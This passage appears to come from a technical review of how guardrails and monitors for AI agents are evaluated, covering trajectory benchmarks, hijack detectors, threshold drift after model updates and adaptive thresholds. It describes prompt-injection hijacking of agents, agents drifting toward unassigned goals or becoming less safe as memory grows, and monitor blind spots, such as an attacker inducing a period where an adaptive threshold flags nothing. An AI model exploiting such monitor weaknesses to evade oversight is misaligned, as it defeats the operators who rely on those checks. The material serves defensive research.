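| Most likely to be wrong | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| Highest probability of error × consequence | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL, which also weighs the cost of each type of check | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a limit on each task's total risk | 11.82% | 4.3% |

The second rule allowed slightly less harm than CASEL but needed about 2.5 approvals per task, compared with 1.7 for CASEL. The limit on total risk made the outcome worse with the same amount of computing. Once a task had reached the limit, the system used its checks on later, low-risk actions. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works, so the simulation compares the rules under those assumptions and does not estimate how much harm the rules would prevent in use.

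### What recorded trajectories can show

Live tests are slow, and two guardrails may face different situations because the agent reacts each time a guardrail blocks an action. Researchers can test every guardrail on the same recorded trajectories instead, but a recording can't show what the agent would have done after being blocked.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 complete generated trajectories, 497 of them unsafe. In some, a risk that enters early takes effect several turns later. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, had the highest F1, 76.7%; flagging every trajectory would score 66.4%. Its recall was 87.1%, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe trajectories. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built for conversations, found 3.8% of the unsafe ones. GPT-5.4 identified the source of the risk in 33.6% of the unsafe trajectories. Operators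 need this information to know which tool or document to stop trusting. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) extends the method to two newer agent systems.

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) tested how well 13 general language models and seven specialised guardrails detect harm that occurs partway through a trajectory. Scores correlated strongly (0.79) with the models' skill with structured data, such as the format in which agents write tool calls, but had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks. A good result on a chat safety benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a guardrail can supervise an agent. The general models did better than the specialised guardrails, and accuracy remained stable on longer trajectories.

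*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) points out that TraceSafe has no separate class for attacks that the agent resisted. The *AgentDrift* benchmark has 12,536 synthetic trajectories, with all 71,024 steps labeled. It includes 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 that the agent resisted, and 1,500 hard negatives. In some attacks, the agent takes one or two harmful steps and then returns to the user's task. A simple classifier caught 88.0% of complete takeovers but only 8.2% of these partial ones.

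| Benchmark | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Whether attacks succeed and tasks get done with the guardrail on | Which steps were harmful, or how the guardrail handles harm without an attacker |
| ATBench | Whether a guardrail recognises harm somewhere in a finished trajectory | Whether the alarm would have come in time, or how often deployed agents cause harm |
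| TraceSafe | Whether a guardrail recognises one bad step partway through | Whether it can tell a successful attack from one the agent resisted |
| StepShield | How soon the alarm follows the first harmful step | How the guardrail handles planted instructions, or agents that don't write code |
| AgentDrift | Which steps an attack affected, and whether the agent resisted it | Whether a guardrail works on agents outside this synthetic data |

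### Rare attacks

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of programs that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in agents' trajectories. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, depending on the evaluation. None varied that share, and six had no test on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed relevant work.

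They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift and on recorded AgentDojo runs. Each detector scores a finished session, and an alert sends the session to an analyst. They set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and did not change it for the test. The table shows results for three detectors on AgentDrift, first with familiar tools and then with every tool name hidden.

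| Information the detector uses | AUROC | False positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence | AUROC, all tools new | False positive rate, all tools new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as the number of steps | 0.830 | 28.4% | 5.4% | 0.830 | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and which tools the agent used | 0.879 | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.787 | 65.7% |
| Behaviour and the order of the tool calls | 0.936 | 4.5% | 23.8% | 0.674 | 73.7% |

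If 2% of sessions were hijacked, most of the second detector's alerts would be false, despite its AUROC of 0.879. It would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and only about 15 would be correct. The 2% is an assumption, because the share of real sessions that attackers hijack is unknown.

Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The second detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary trajectories and 38.7% of hard negatives. At the same 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

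### New tools

Organisations keep adding tools, so Abbasi and colleagues also measure tool coverage:

tool coverage = test calls to tools that appeared in training / all test calls

Hiding more tool names removed the advantage of the detectors that relied on tools. At about 50% coverage, the detector that used both behaviour and tools performed the same as the one that used behaviour alone. When no tools were familiar, the ranking of all three detectors reversed, so a buyer who chose the best detector on a standard test would have chosen the worst one for an agent with entirely new tools.

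This happens mainly because the detector that follows the order of tool calls represents every unfamiliar tool with the same "unknown" input, which never occurred in training. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced 20% of the tool names with "unknown" during training, a technique called dropout, the detector's AUROC with no familiar tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794. Its false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, and its AUROC with familiar tools did not fall.

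Thresholds can fail even without this gap. Another detector converts each step's text, including the tool's name, into numbers, so it can still represent a new tool. When the researchers left all banking tasks out of its training, it still ranked banking trajectories well, with an AUROC of 0.917. But at its old threshold, its recall on them was only 34.5%.

### A new benchmark

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so the AgentDojo trajectories contain usable signals.

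Part of the explanation is that both benchmarks contain accidental clues. A detector that used all the text in a trajectory had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, where each category of trajectory has its own template. The token "2026", for instance, occurs in 74% of the ordinary training trajectories but only 5% of the attacked ones. On AgentDojo, a rule that looks for five fixed phrases from the attacks had an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also occur in 95% of the unsuccessful attacks, so the rule detects attempted attacks whether or not the agent obeyed.

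AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did transfer. It prompts a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set, given the user's request and the agent's actions so far. It was not trained on either benchmark. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with the open-weight model Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These scores may be somewhat optimistic, since Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo. The next table uses the monitor's own decision rule, which flags a session if the monitor flags any step.

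| Model and benchmark | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

With Llama 3.3, most alerts would therefore be false despite the high AUROC. On AgentDojo, true alerts would outnumber false ones only if attackers had hijacked more than about 16% of sessions. Attacks made up roughly 16% or more of each of the eleven audited evaluations, so tests with such a mix would hardly have revealed the problem. Claude's 32% precision on AgentDojo is uncertain (95% interval 20% to 59%) because only 392 of the recorded runs contained no attacks.

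Claude was also better at distinguishing failed attacks from successful ones. On AgentDojo, it flagged 6.3% of failed attacks, while Llama flagged 21.2%. Whether those flags are errors depends on what the operator wants. An operator may want to know about a failed attack without interrupting an agent that has already resisted it.

### Seven recommendations and their limits

Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for evaluating such detectors:

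1. Report AUROC together with precision, and with average precision over all thresholds, at stated prevalences such as 1% to 10%.
2. Describe the harmless cases behind every precision figure, and report false positive rates for each type of harmless case and recall for each type of attack.
3. Report tool coverage for every test, and include a test in which many of the tools are new.
4. Set thresholds without using test data, and report how they perform on each test set. If new tools are likely, train with dropout.
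5. Include a simple text-based detector to reveal accidental clues in the benchmark, and check whether scores depend on features that an attacker controls.
6. When testing a detector on a new benchmark, also train one on that benchmark for comparison. State how unsuccessful attacks are labelled.
7. Test ready-made monitors in the same way, using their own decision rules at a stated prevalence.

The evidence for the first two is the strongest, because the effect of prevalence on precision is arithmetic. The findings on new tools come mostly from AgentDrift, where each field of work shares no tools with the others. When the researchers left out one type of software at a time on AgentDojo, they did not consistently find the reversal between the detector that used only behaviour and the one that also used tools. The transfer result covers one pair of benchmarks in one direction. The two benchmarks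 differ in their tools, attacks, labels and sources, so it's unclear which difference caused the failure. The study also didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector.

The study scored finished sessions, so none of the seven recommendations covers timing or task completion. Its recall is the share of hijacked sessions that an analyst could find afterwards. For a guardrail that blocks actions, an evaluation also has to report how many harmful actions the agent still carried out, how soon the guardrail raised an alarm, and how many tasks the agent completed.

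## Why does a fixed threshold stop working when the agent changes?

An operator sets a fixed threshold using the scores a guardrail gives at the time. The threshold stays the same when a later change, called drift, alters what those scores mean. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible sources of drift, including users' prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy. Attackers also change their methods.

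The table shows the usual effect of each change if everything else stays the same.

| What changes | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests, such as those from a new group of customers | Unchanged | Rises or falls | Moves the opposite way |
| Prevalence of harm | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises or falls with prevalence |
| The model or its tools | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | Rises or falls |
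| The policy | Falls if new rules cover harm that the guardrail misses | Rises if new rules allow content that it flags | Falls if new rules allow content that it flags |
| Attackers' methods | Usually falls | Unchanged | Falls with recall |

A change in how often interactions are harmful is easy to overlook. A guardrail with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 1,089 of 100,000 interactions when 0.1% are harmful. If the agent starts to produce ten times as many harmful interactions, the guardrail flags 1,890, an increase of only 74%, while the number of harmful interactions it misses rises from 10 to 100.

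The effect of a model update depends on the guardrail's design. A classifier with its own weights still gives the same text the same score after the agent's model changes, although the new model may write different text. A probe scores the model's activations, so an update can change the score for the same prompt. A judge can also score the same text differently after its own provider updates it. This may have happened with Claude Opus 4.7, which wrongly flagged twice as many genuine references in September as in May.

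### The same ranking at a different operating point

Suppose the scores of harmless cases follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful cases follow a curve of the same shape with a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless cases and 75% of the harmful ones.

An update then raises every score by one standard deviation. The threshold is now only 1.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so the false positive rate is

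1 − Φ(1.33) = 9.2%

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z.

| | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Every score one standard deviation higher | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Every score one standard deviation lower | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

AUROC doesn't change because the cases stay in the same order. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the upward shift reduces precision from 7% to 1%, but an operator who measured only recall would think it had improved the guardrail.

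A change in spread has a similar effect. If the harmless mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.25, the threshold flags 3.1% of harmless cases.

### Sixteen model updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. The main results cover 16 updates, two of which they also tested on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. Each result is an average over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

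A case counted as damaged if the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The first nine cases were mostly updates that turned a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. The rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine were mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, and the rate doubled in two of them and fell sharply in one.

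| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to its instruction-following version | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B to its first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
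| Mistral 7B Instruct 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, the largest increase in the study. The 17.4 is the average of the ratios from the separate divisions, so it differs slightly from 15.12 / 1.01. AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other case had a larger change in either direction. Recall rose in all ten cases where the false positive rate at least doubled, as it does in the worked example. In the last row, recall fell by half and there were almost no false alarms, which closely matches the example's downward shift.

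Results were worse on hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A probe at a middle layer of Mistral 7B flagged 5.3% of XSTest's harmless prompts before the update and 48.0% after it.

Large proportional changes were less common with a looser target of flagging 5% of harmless prompts. The rate at least doubled in five of the 18 cases and fell to half or less in one. This may be because, if scores follow a normal curve, a rise in scores of one standard deviation multiplies a 1% rate by 9.2 but a 5% rate by only 5.2.

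Shire and Kim did not register these counts in advance. They chose the twofold cut-off after seeing the first scores, and four of the ten increases are too close to it to be certain. The contrast between eight damaged cases and three is also hard to interpret, because the models in the first group read raw prompts without the formatting that chat models normally receive, which may account for some of the damage.

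Before scoring the second group of updates, the researchers made their main registered prediction, which was that changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores would account for the change in the false positive rate. They expected a calculation based on those changes to come within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of 63 combinations of update and network layer. It did so in 90.5%, but most of those rates had barely moved. Among the 22 that had moved, it came that close in 77.3%, compared with 40.9% for a calculation that ignored the change in spread. The researchers registered their predictions as dated entries in their own repository, not in a public registry. Of 107 predictions, 69 held, and 17 of those were identities or routine checks.

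The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same number of steps on general instructions. They had registered a prediction that the safety dataset would do more damage at all three training lengths, and it did, although each dataset had only one training run. They had also predicted that damage would grow with more training, but it did not. An update meant to make a model safer can therefore make its guardrail raise many more false alarms.

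### Checks after an update

To compare ways of noticing the damage, Shire and Kim used 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group.

| Check | Damaged cases caught | Undamaged cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 0% |
| Estimated false positive rate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for any change in scores | 96.6% | 45.7% |

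The estimate needs no new labels. The operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the updated model, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and compares the tails of two normal curves at the threshold T:

ratio = [1 − Φ((T − new mean) / new SD)] / [1 − Φ((T − old mean) / old SD)]

The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For example, if the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, a threshold of 2.33 should flag about 6.4% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well, so an operator can start with that.

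The detection rates for the estimate are descriptive, but the comparison with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was a registered prediction. As predicted, the test cleared fewer undamaged cases than the estimate did.

The AUROC rule from Duan (2026), *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. It helps detect a different kind of damage, in which the probe gets worse at ranking positive cases above negative ones. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of frozen probes and updates on two open models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of combinations after fine-tuning, but in only 1.9% after quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Shire and Kim found much smaller changes in AUROC in their own fine-tuned models and could not explain the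 difference. An operator therefore needs to check both the ranking and the operating point.

### Resetting the threshold

The simplest fix is to rescore the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and set a new threshold from those scores. In all nine cases of the first group, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold does not necessarily restore recall, however. For Mistral 7B, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

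Shire and Kim cite a similar study, still under review, in which a reset worked only if the harmless prompts came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold.

The reset also depends on a clean reference set, because harmful prompts in the set push the threshold up. When a set of 1,000 included an attacker's ten highest-scoring harmful prompts, the guardrail flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Five such prompts cut recall by at least 10 percentage points in four of the nine cases.

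Another fix is to set the new threshold so that it flags the same share of unlabelled messages as before. This works if the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When that share rose from 1% to 5% between the old and new samples, recall fell to between 21% and 32%, because the extra harmful prompts took up much of the fixed share of flagged messages.

Duan repaired probes by mapping the updated model's activations back to the old model's, which restored enough AUROC in all 111 damaged combinations tested. Shire and Kim found that such a map does not reliably restore the operating point. With one method of fitting the map, the false positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

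If operators check only overall figures, someone who controls the update can also hide a drop in recall for one category of harm. Operators therefore need labelled harmful prompts for each category.

### What drift alarms can miss

Operators also use general drift alarms, which compare recent scores or outputs with older ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

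D = max |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

Here F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. The test can be more sensitive near the centre of a distribution than in its tails, as the database site SQLServerCentral notes, but a guardrail's threshold is usually in a tail. Suppose the false positive rate is 1%, and then 2% of harmless cases move from just below the threshold to just above it. The rate triples to 3%, but D is only about 0.02. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new scores, D must reach about 0.06 to trigger an alarm at the usual 5% level. With 100,000 of each, 0.006 is enough, so the test also flags changes that affect no verdict.

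Divergence measures sort scores into bins and compare the share in each. Two common ones are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the population stability index (PSI):

KL = Σ new_i × ln(new_i / old_i)

PSI = Σ (new_i − old_i) × ln(new_i / old_i)

The terms new_i and old_i are the shares of new and old scores in bin i. If ten bins each hold a tenth of the old scores, the top bin contains the highest 10%. Those cases could all move above the threshold, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 10%, without changing either measure.

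Small samples cause the opposite problem, false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not drift. With 50 records a day, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 days. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/50 = 0.18, close to the alarm level of 0.2, and any of 14 features could trigger an alarm. Singh recommends the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test as a default, but the study used tabular data and an artificial shift in age, so it is weak evidence for a guardrail on text.

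A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable one at a time:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the latest score, in standard deviations above its old mean, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With k = 0.5 and an alarm level of 5, a lasting rise of one standard deviation triggers an alarm after about ten cases on average. A rise smaller than k can go unnoticed for a long time. If scores are already drifting when the operator measures the old mean, that drift becomes part of the baseline.

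The alarm level is hard to choose for text. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that classical methods often assume a known or simple distribution before the change, which is impractical for generative AI. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which monitors language models' decisions, sets its alarm levels by simulation so that at most 5% of streams without a shift trigger an alarm. Its detectors include a CUSUM and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

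Even a well-set threshold fails if the signal it monitors doesn't track the harm. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three older language models 100-turn tasks such as keeping track of a budget. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions became no harder. As accuracy fell, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers became more alike, and their logical coherence fell only slightly. None of the drift detectors gave a reliable early warning across models. The decline started at the first turn, before a detector could establish a baseline.

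Şenol also derives the smallest drop in accuracy that n independent cases can reveal:

smallest drop = (1.645 × σ₀ + 0.842 × σ₁) / √n

The constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and give an 80% chance of detection. Each σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy before or after the drop. Starting from 80% accuracy, the smallest drop that 20 turns of one conversation can reveal is about 24 percentage points, and pooling six conversations reduces this to 10. By the same formula, detecting a fall in a guardrail's recall from 90% to 80% takes about 69 harmful cases. Lost recall is hard to notice because, at a prevalence of 0.1%, finding that many cases means labelling roughly 69,000 interactions.

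One way to avoid alarms about harmless changes is to monitor the estimated error rate itself. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this by combining a limited number of human labels with labels from another language model. In a question-answering test, the method's false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target. The method requires people to keep labelling new cases.

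### Drift in an agent's behaviour

An agent's behaviour can change without any update because its memory and its record of earlier steps keep growing. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household while they stored experience from harmless tasks only. Attacks on the agents soon succeeded more often, and no model returned to its original level of safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found unsafe behaviour in agents with a memory of past tasks but none in the same models without one.

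In both experiments, the agents did more harm even though the model's weights had not changed. A guardrail with unchanged recall would let more harm through, and a check run only after model updates would not detect the increase.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models trade in a simulated stock market, with the goal of maximising profit, while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. They measured drift as the share of the budget invested against the assigned goal. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study with a simulated stock market, found drift in every agent it tested. The newer models in the 2026 study showed almost none over 30 steps, but several adopted the drift of GPT-4o-mini when they took over from it partway through a task. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Each experiment had only ten runs per model, and results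 varied considerably between runs. The results suggest that replacing a drifting agent with a better model may not stop the drift if the new model continues from the old agent's record.

Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows, including both the agents and their surroundings. *Agent Drift* reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in drifting systems, and that drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. The simulation's parameters determined which results counted as correct, so these figures follow from Rath's assumptions and do not measure how quickly real agents drift.

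Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, nevertheless cite Rath's 73 interactions as observed data to support their claim that agents without adaptive oversight cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations. They give four causes of decline: changes in behaviour, attackers who learn the limits, bias that reinforces itself, and settings that no longer suit the environment. They propose applying KL divergence to an agent's tool calls and outcomes, but leave testing to later work.

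Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that output alarms can miss a change in an agent's reasoning. A credit agent might keep approving 73% of applications but for different reasons, which an attacker could exploit. They propose comparing the agent's written reasoning with a stored baseline, but acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

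Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the idea only on artificial vectors, without running a language model, but their simulation reveals a statistical error that could also affect real monitors. One way to set the alarm level is to split 500 baseline records into halves and measure how much the halves differ. But the monitor compares all 500 with the latest 100, and an average of 100 records varies more than an average of 250. A monitor meant to flag 5% of unchanged agents therefore flagged about 90% of those in the highest risk tier. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 records to set the alarm level fixed the problem. The baseline becomes invalid when a provider updates the model, so Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent until the operator has built and checked a new baseline.

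## How can a threshold adapt without creating blind spots?

An operator can reset a threshold by hand after a model update, but an agent with a growing memory may change a little every day. With an adaptive threshold, a program compares a measured quantity with a target after each case or each day, then raises or lowers the threshold to bring the quantity closer to the target. The risk that the threshold also adjusts to harmful changes depends mainly on which quantity the program measures.

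| Quantity the threshold follows | What the operator needs | What stays steady | Effect if unsafe actions become more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert rate | A count of alerts | Reviewers' workload | The threshold rises and recall falls |
| Error rate on confirmed harmless cases | People who confirm that cases are harmless | False positive rate | The threshold stays where it is |
| Recent behaviour | A record of the agent's usual actions | Rate of alarms about unusual behaviour | The unsafe actions may become part of "usual" |
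| Estimated risk (probability of an error × damage) | Good estimates of both | Risk accepted per action | More actions go to a check, if the estimates are right |

### The update of Gibbs and Candès

The best-known rule for following an error rate is adaptive conformal inference, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It builds on the conformal method for setting a threshold to a false alarm budget α. In the adaptive version, the level that determines the threshold changes after every outcome:

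α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

The next level equals the current level plus a step size times the difference between the target error and the observed error. Gibbs and Candès wrote the rule for predictions that come as a range, where an error means that the true value fell outside the range. For a guardrail, err_t can be 1 when a harmless case triggers an alarm and 0 when it passes. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.005, the rule works like this:

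1. The level starts at 1%, so the threshold is the score that 1% of the reference cases exceed.
2. The guardrail flags a harmless case. The level falls to 0.01 + 0.005 × (0.01 − 1) = 0.505%, and the threshold rises.
3. The next harmless case passes. The level rises to 0.00505 + 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.51%, and the threshold falls slightly.
4. After 99 harmless cases without another false alarm, the level is back at 1%.

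A larger step follows changes faster but makes the threshold swing more. Whatever the step, the average error over T outcomes approaches the target:

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 199 / T. After 19,900 confirmed harmless cases, the false positive rate so far is within 1 percentage point of its target, and after 199,000 it is within 0.1 points. This holds for any sequence of cases, however the agent changes.

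The rule works well when outcomes arrive promptly. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks with ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The adaptive ranges stayed close to that rate for all 12, while fixed ranges strayed far from it for some, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. *Green SARC* (2026) applied the rule to limits on what AI agents' work will cost. A fixed limit set using short conversations covered 98.8% of the costs of long ones instead of the intended 90%, so it rejected work needlessly. The adaptive limit covered 90.0%.

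Unlike stock prices and computing bills, labels for harm are usually not available soon after each prediction. Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that periodic checks may reveal a decline in accuracy only after days or weeks.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure safety at any given moment. In the example, three false alarms in a row push the level down to −0.485%. While the level is below zero, the threshold is infinite, so the guardrail flags nothing until about 97 more harmless cases have passed. Any harmful action in that period gets through, whatever its score, even though the long-run false-alarm rate still meets its target. An attacker might deliberately cause such a pause by sending harmless requests that look harmful, if reviewers quickly confirm them as harmless.

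Sudden changes are a problem for any rule that learns from past outcomes. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) notes that an unexpected shift can make the next prediction fail with probability close to one. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a variant that controls the error over shorter periods, but how tightly it does so depends on how fast conditions change.

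### A hundred alerts a day

Adjusting a threshold to keep the alert rate steady requires no labels, but it can hide a rise in unsafe behavior. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and reviewers can handle 100 alerts, so the program adjusts the threshold to produce 100 alerts a day. At first, 50 calls a day are unsafe, and the guardrail catches 45 of them. If the agent then starts making 300 unsafe calls a day, the program still produces only 100 alerts, so the guardrail misses at least 200 unsafe calls.

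| | Before | After, 100 alerts a day (best case) | After, old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Alerts | 100 | 100 | 324 |
| Unsafe calls flagged | 45 | 100 | 270 |
| Harmless calls flagged | 55 | 0 | 54 |
| Unsafe calls missed | 5 | 200 | 30 |
| Recall | 90% | 33% | 90% |
| Precision | 45% | 100% | 83% |

With 100 alerts and 300 unsafe calls, recall can't exceed a third. Yet the numbers the operator can easily observe look good, because the workload is steady and reviewers confirm a larger share of the alerts. Under the old threshold, the number of alerts would have tripled, warning the operator.

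*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) observes that the number of alerts reviewers can handle, not a desired precision, determines the operating point in practice. It adds that a budget for all alerts is equivalent to a budget for false alarms only while misuse is rare. In the example, 3% of calls are unsafe after the change, which is no longer rare for a guardrail that may flag only 1% of calls.

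Separating the threshold for acting from the number of cases people review solves the problem. The guardrail can hold all 324 calls while reviewers look at 100 of them, and the excess serves as an alarm. If reviewers choose at random, about 37 of the 54 harmless calls will wait or fail that day. A threshold that adjusts to the error rate on confirmed harmless cases also avoids the problem, since unsafe calls don't enter its calculation. However, it won't respond if attackers find a method that gets low scores, so the operator still needs other evidence about recall.

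### Slow change and fast adaptation

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, worked out how much warning an operator gets from a threshold that follows the alert rate. The update is

next threshold = current threshold + η × (alarm − α)

where "alarm" is 1 or 0, α is the target alert rate and η is the step size. If all scores rise permanently by an amount δ, the total number of extra alarms is δ / η, give or take one, however long the change lasts. With a step of 0.05 and a rise of one standard deviation, the operator gets about 20 extra alarms. The alert rate then returns to its target, with the threshold one standard deviation higher.

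If the same rise is spread over 100,000 cases, the 20 extra alarms increase the alert rate from 1% to 1.02%, which few people would notice. The calculation is the same whether the scores rose because customers changed their wording or because the agent began doing something dangerous.

A simple remedy is to chart the threshold itself. Its total movement equals η times the number of excess alarms, so the chart shows accumulated change that a chart of the alert rate does not. The alert rate is still useful. Because the update keeps correcting it, it varies less than ordinary error bars imply, so smaller changes in it are meaningful. In one of Atarmla's simulations, with windows of 3,200 cases, the usual error bars were 5.2 times too wide.

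Some slow changes can't be detected from scores alone. Atarmla proved that if a monitor must tolerate normal drift up to a certain speed, it can't reliably detect a fault that moves scores at up to twice that speed. Suppose scores may normally rise or fall by one point a month. If they were about to fall by one point and a fault pushes them up by two, the net rise of one point looks exactly like normal drift. Better statistics can't fix this, so the operator needs labels or has to tolerate less drift.

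One way to catch gradual drift is to compare today's scores with several baselines. If the average score rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day, it differs from yesterday's by only 0.01, but from the average of the past 90 days by about 0.45 and from the launch baseline after 180 days by 1.8. Leong's monitor uses a frozen baseline for this reason. However, harmless changes also raise alarms. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, the monitor's false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high before its alarm level was based on representative traffic as it was afterward.

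Fast adaptation can hide large changes too. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) paired a classifier that keeps learning from labelled cases with a separate alarm (a CUSUM) that adds up the classifier's errors. At a middle setting, the alarm missed 8% of simulated shifts that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50 points. The alarm needed about 51 cases at the higher error rate to trigger, and the classifier had usually recovered by then. These classifiers were sets of decision trees, but any guardrail that quickly corrects its own errors could keep an alarm from triggering in the same way.

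*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested adaptive and fixed thresholds with a language model that answered multiple-choice questions by giving a set of possible answers. After a harmful shift, the adaptive version left out the right answer 10.7% of the time, close to its 10% target, while the fixed version did so 48.6% of the time. An alarm attached to the fixed version went off. Operators can do the same by comparing each score with both the current threshold and the launch threshold, and attaching alarms to the launch threshold. The second comparison adds almost no computation, although people have to investigate its alarms.

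### Outcomes that nobody sees

An adaptive rule can learn only from observed outcomes. The operator may never hear about a harmful action that the guardrail allowed. When the guardrail blocks a harmless action, the action never runs, so it has no outcome to observe, and the user may leave without complaining.

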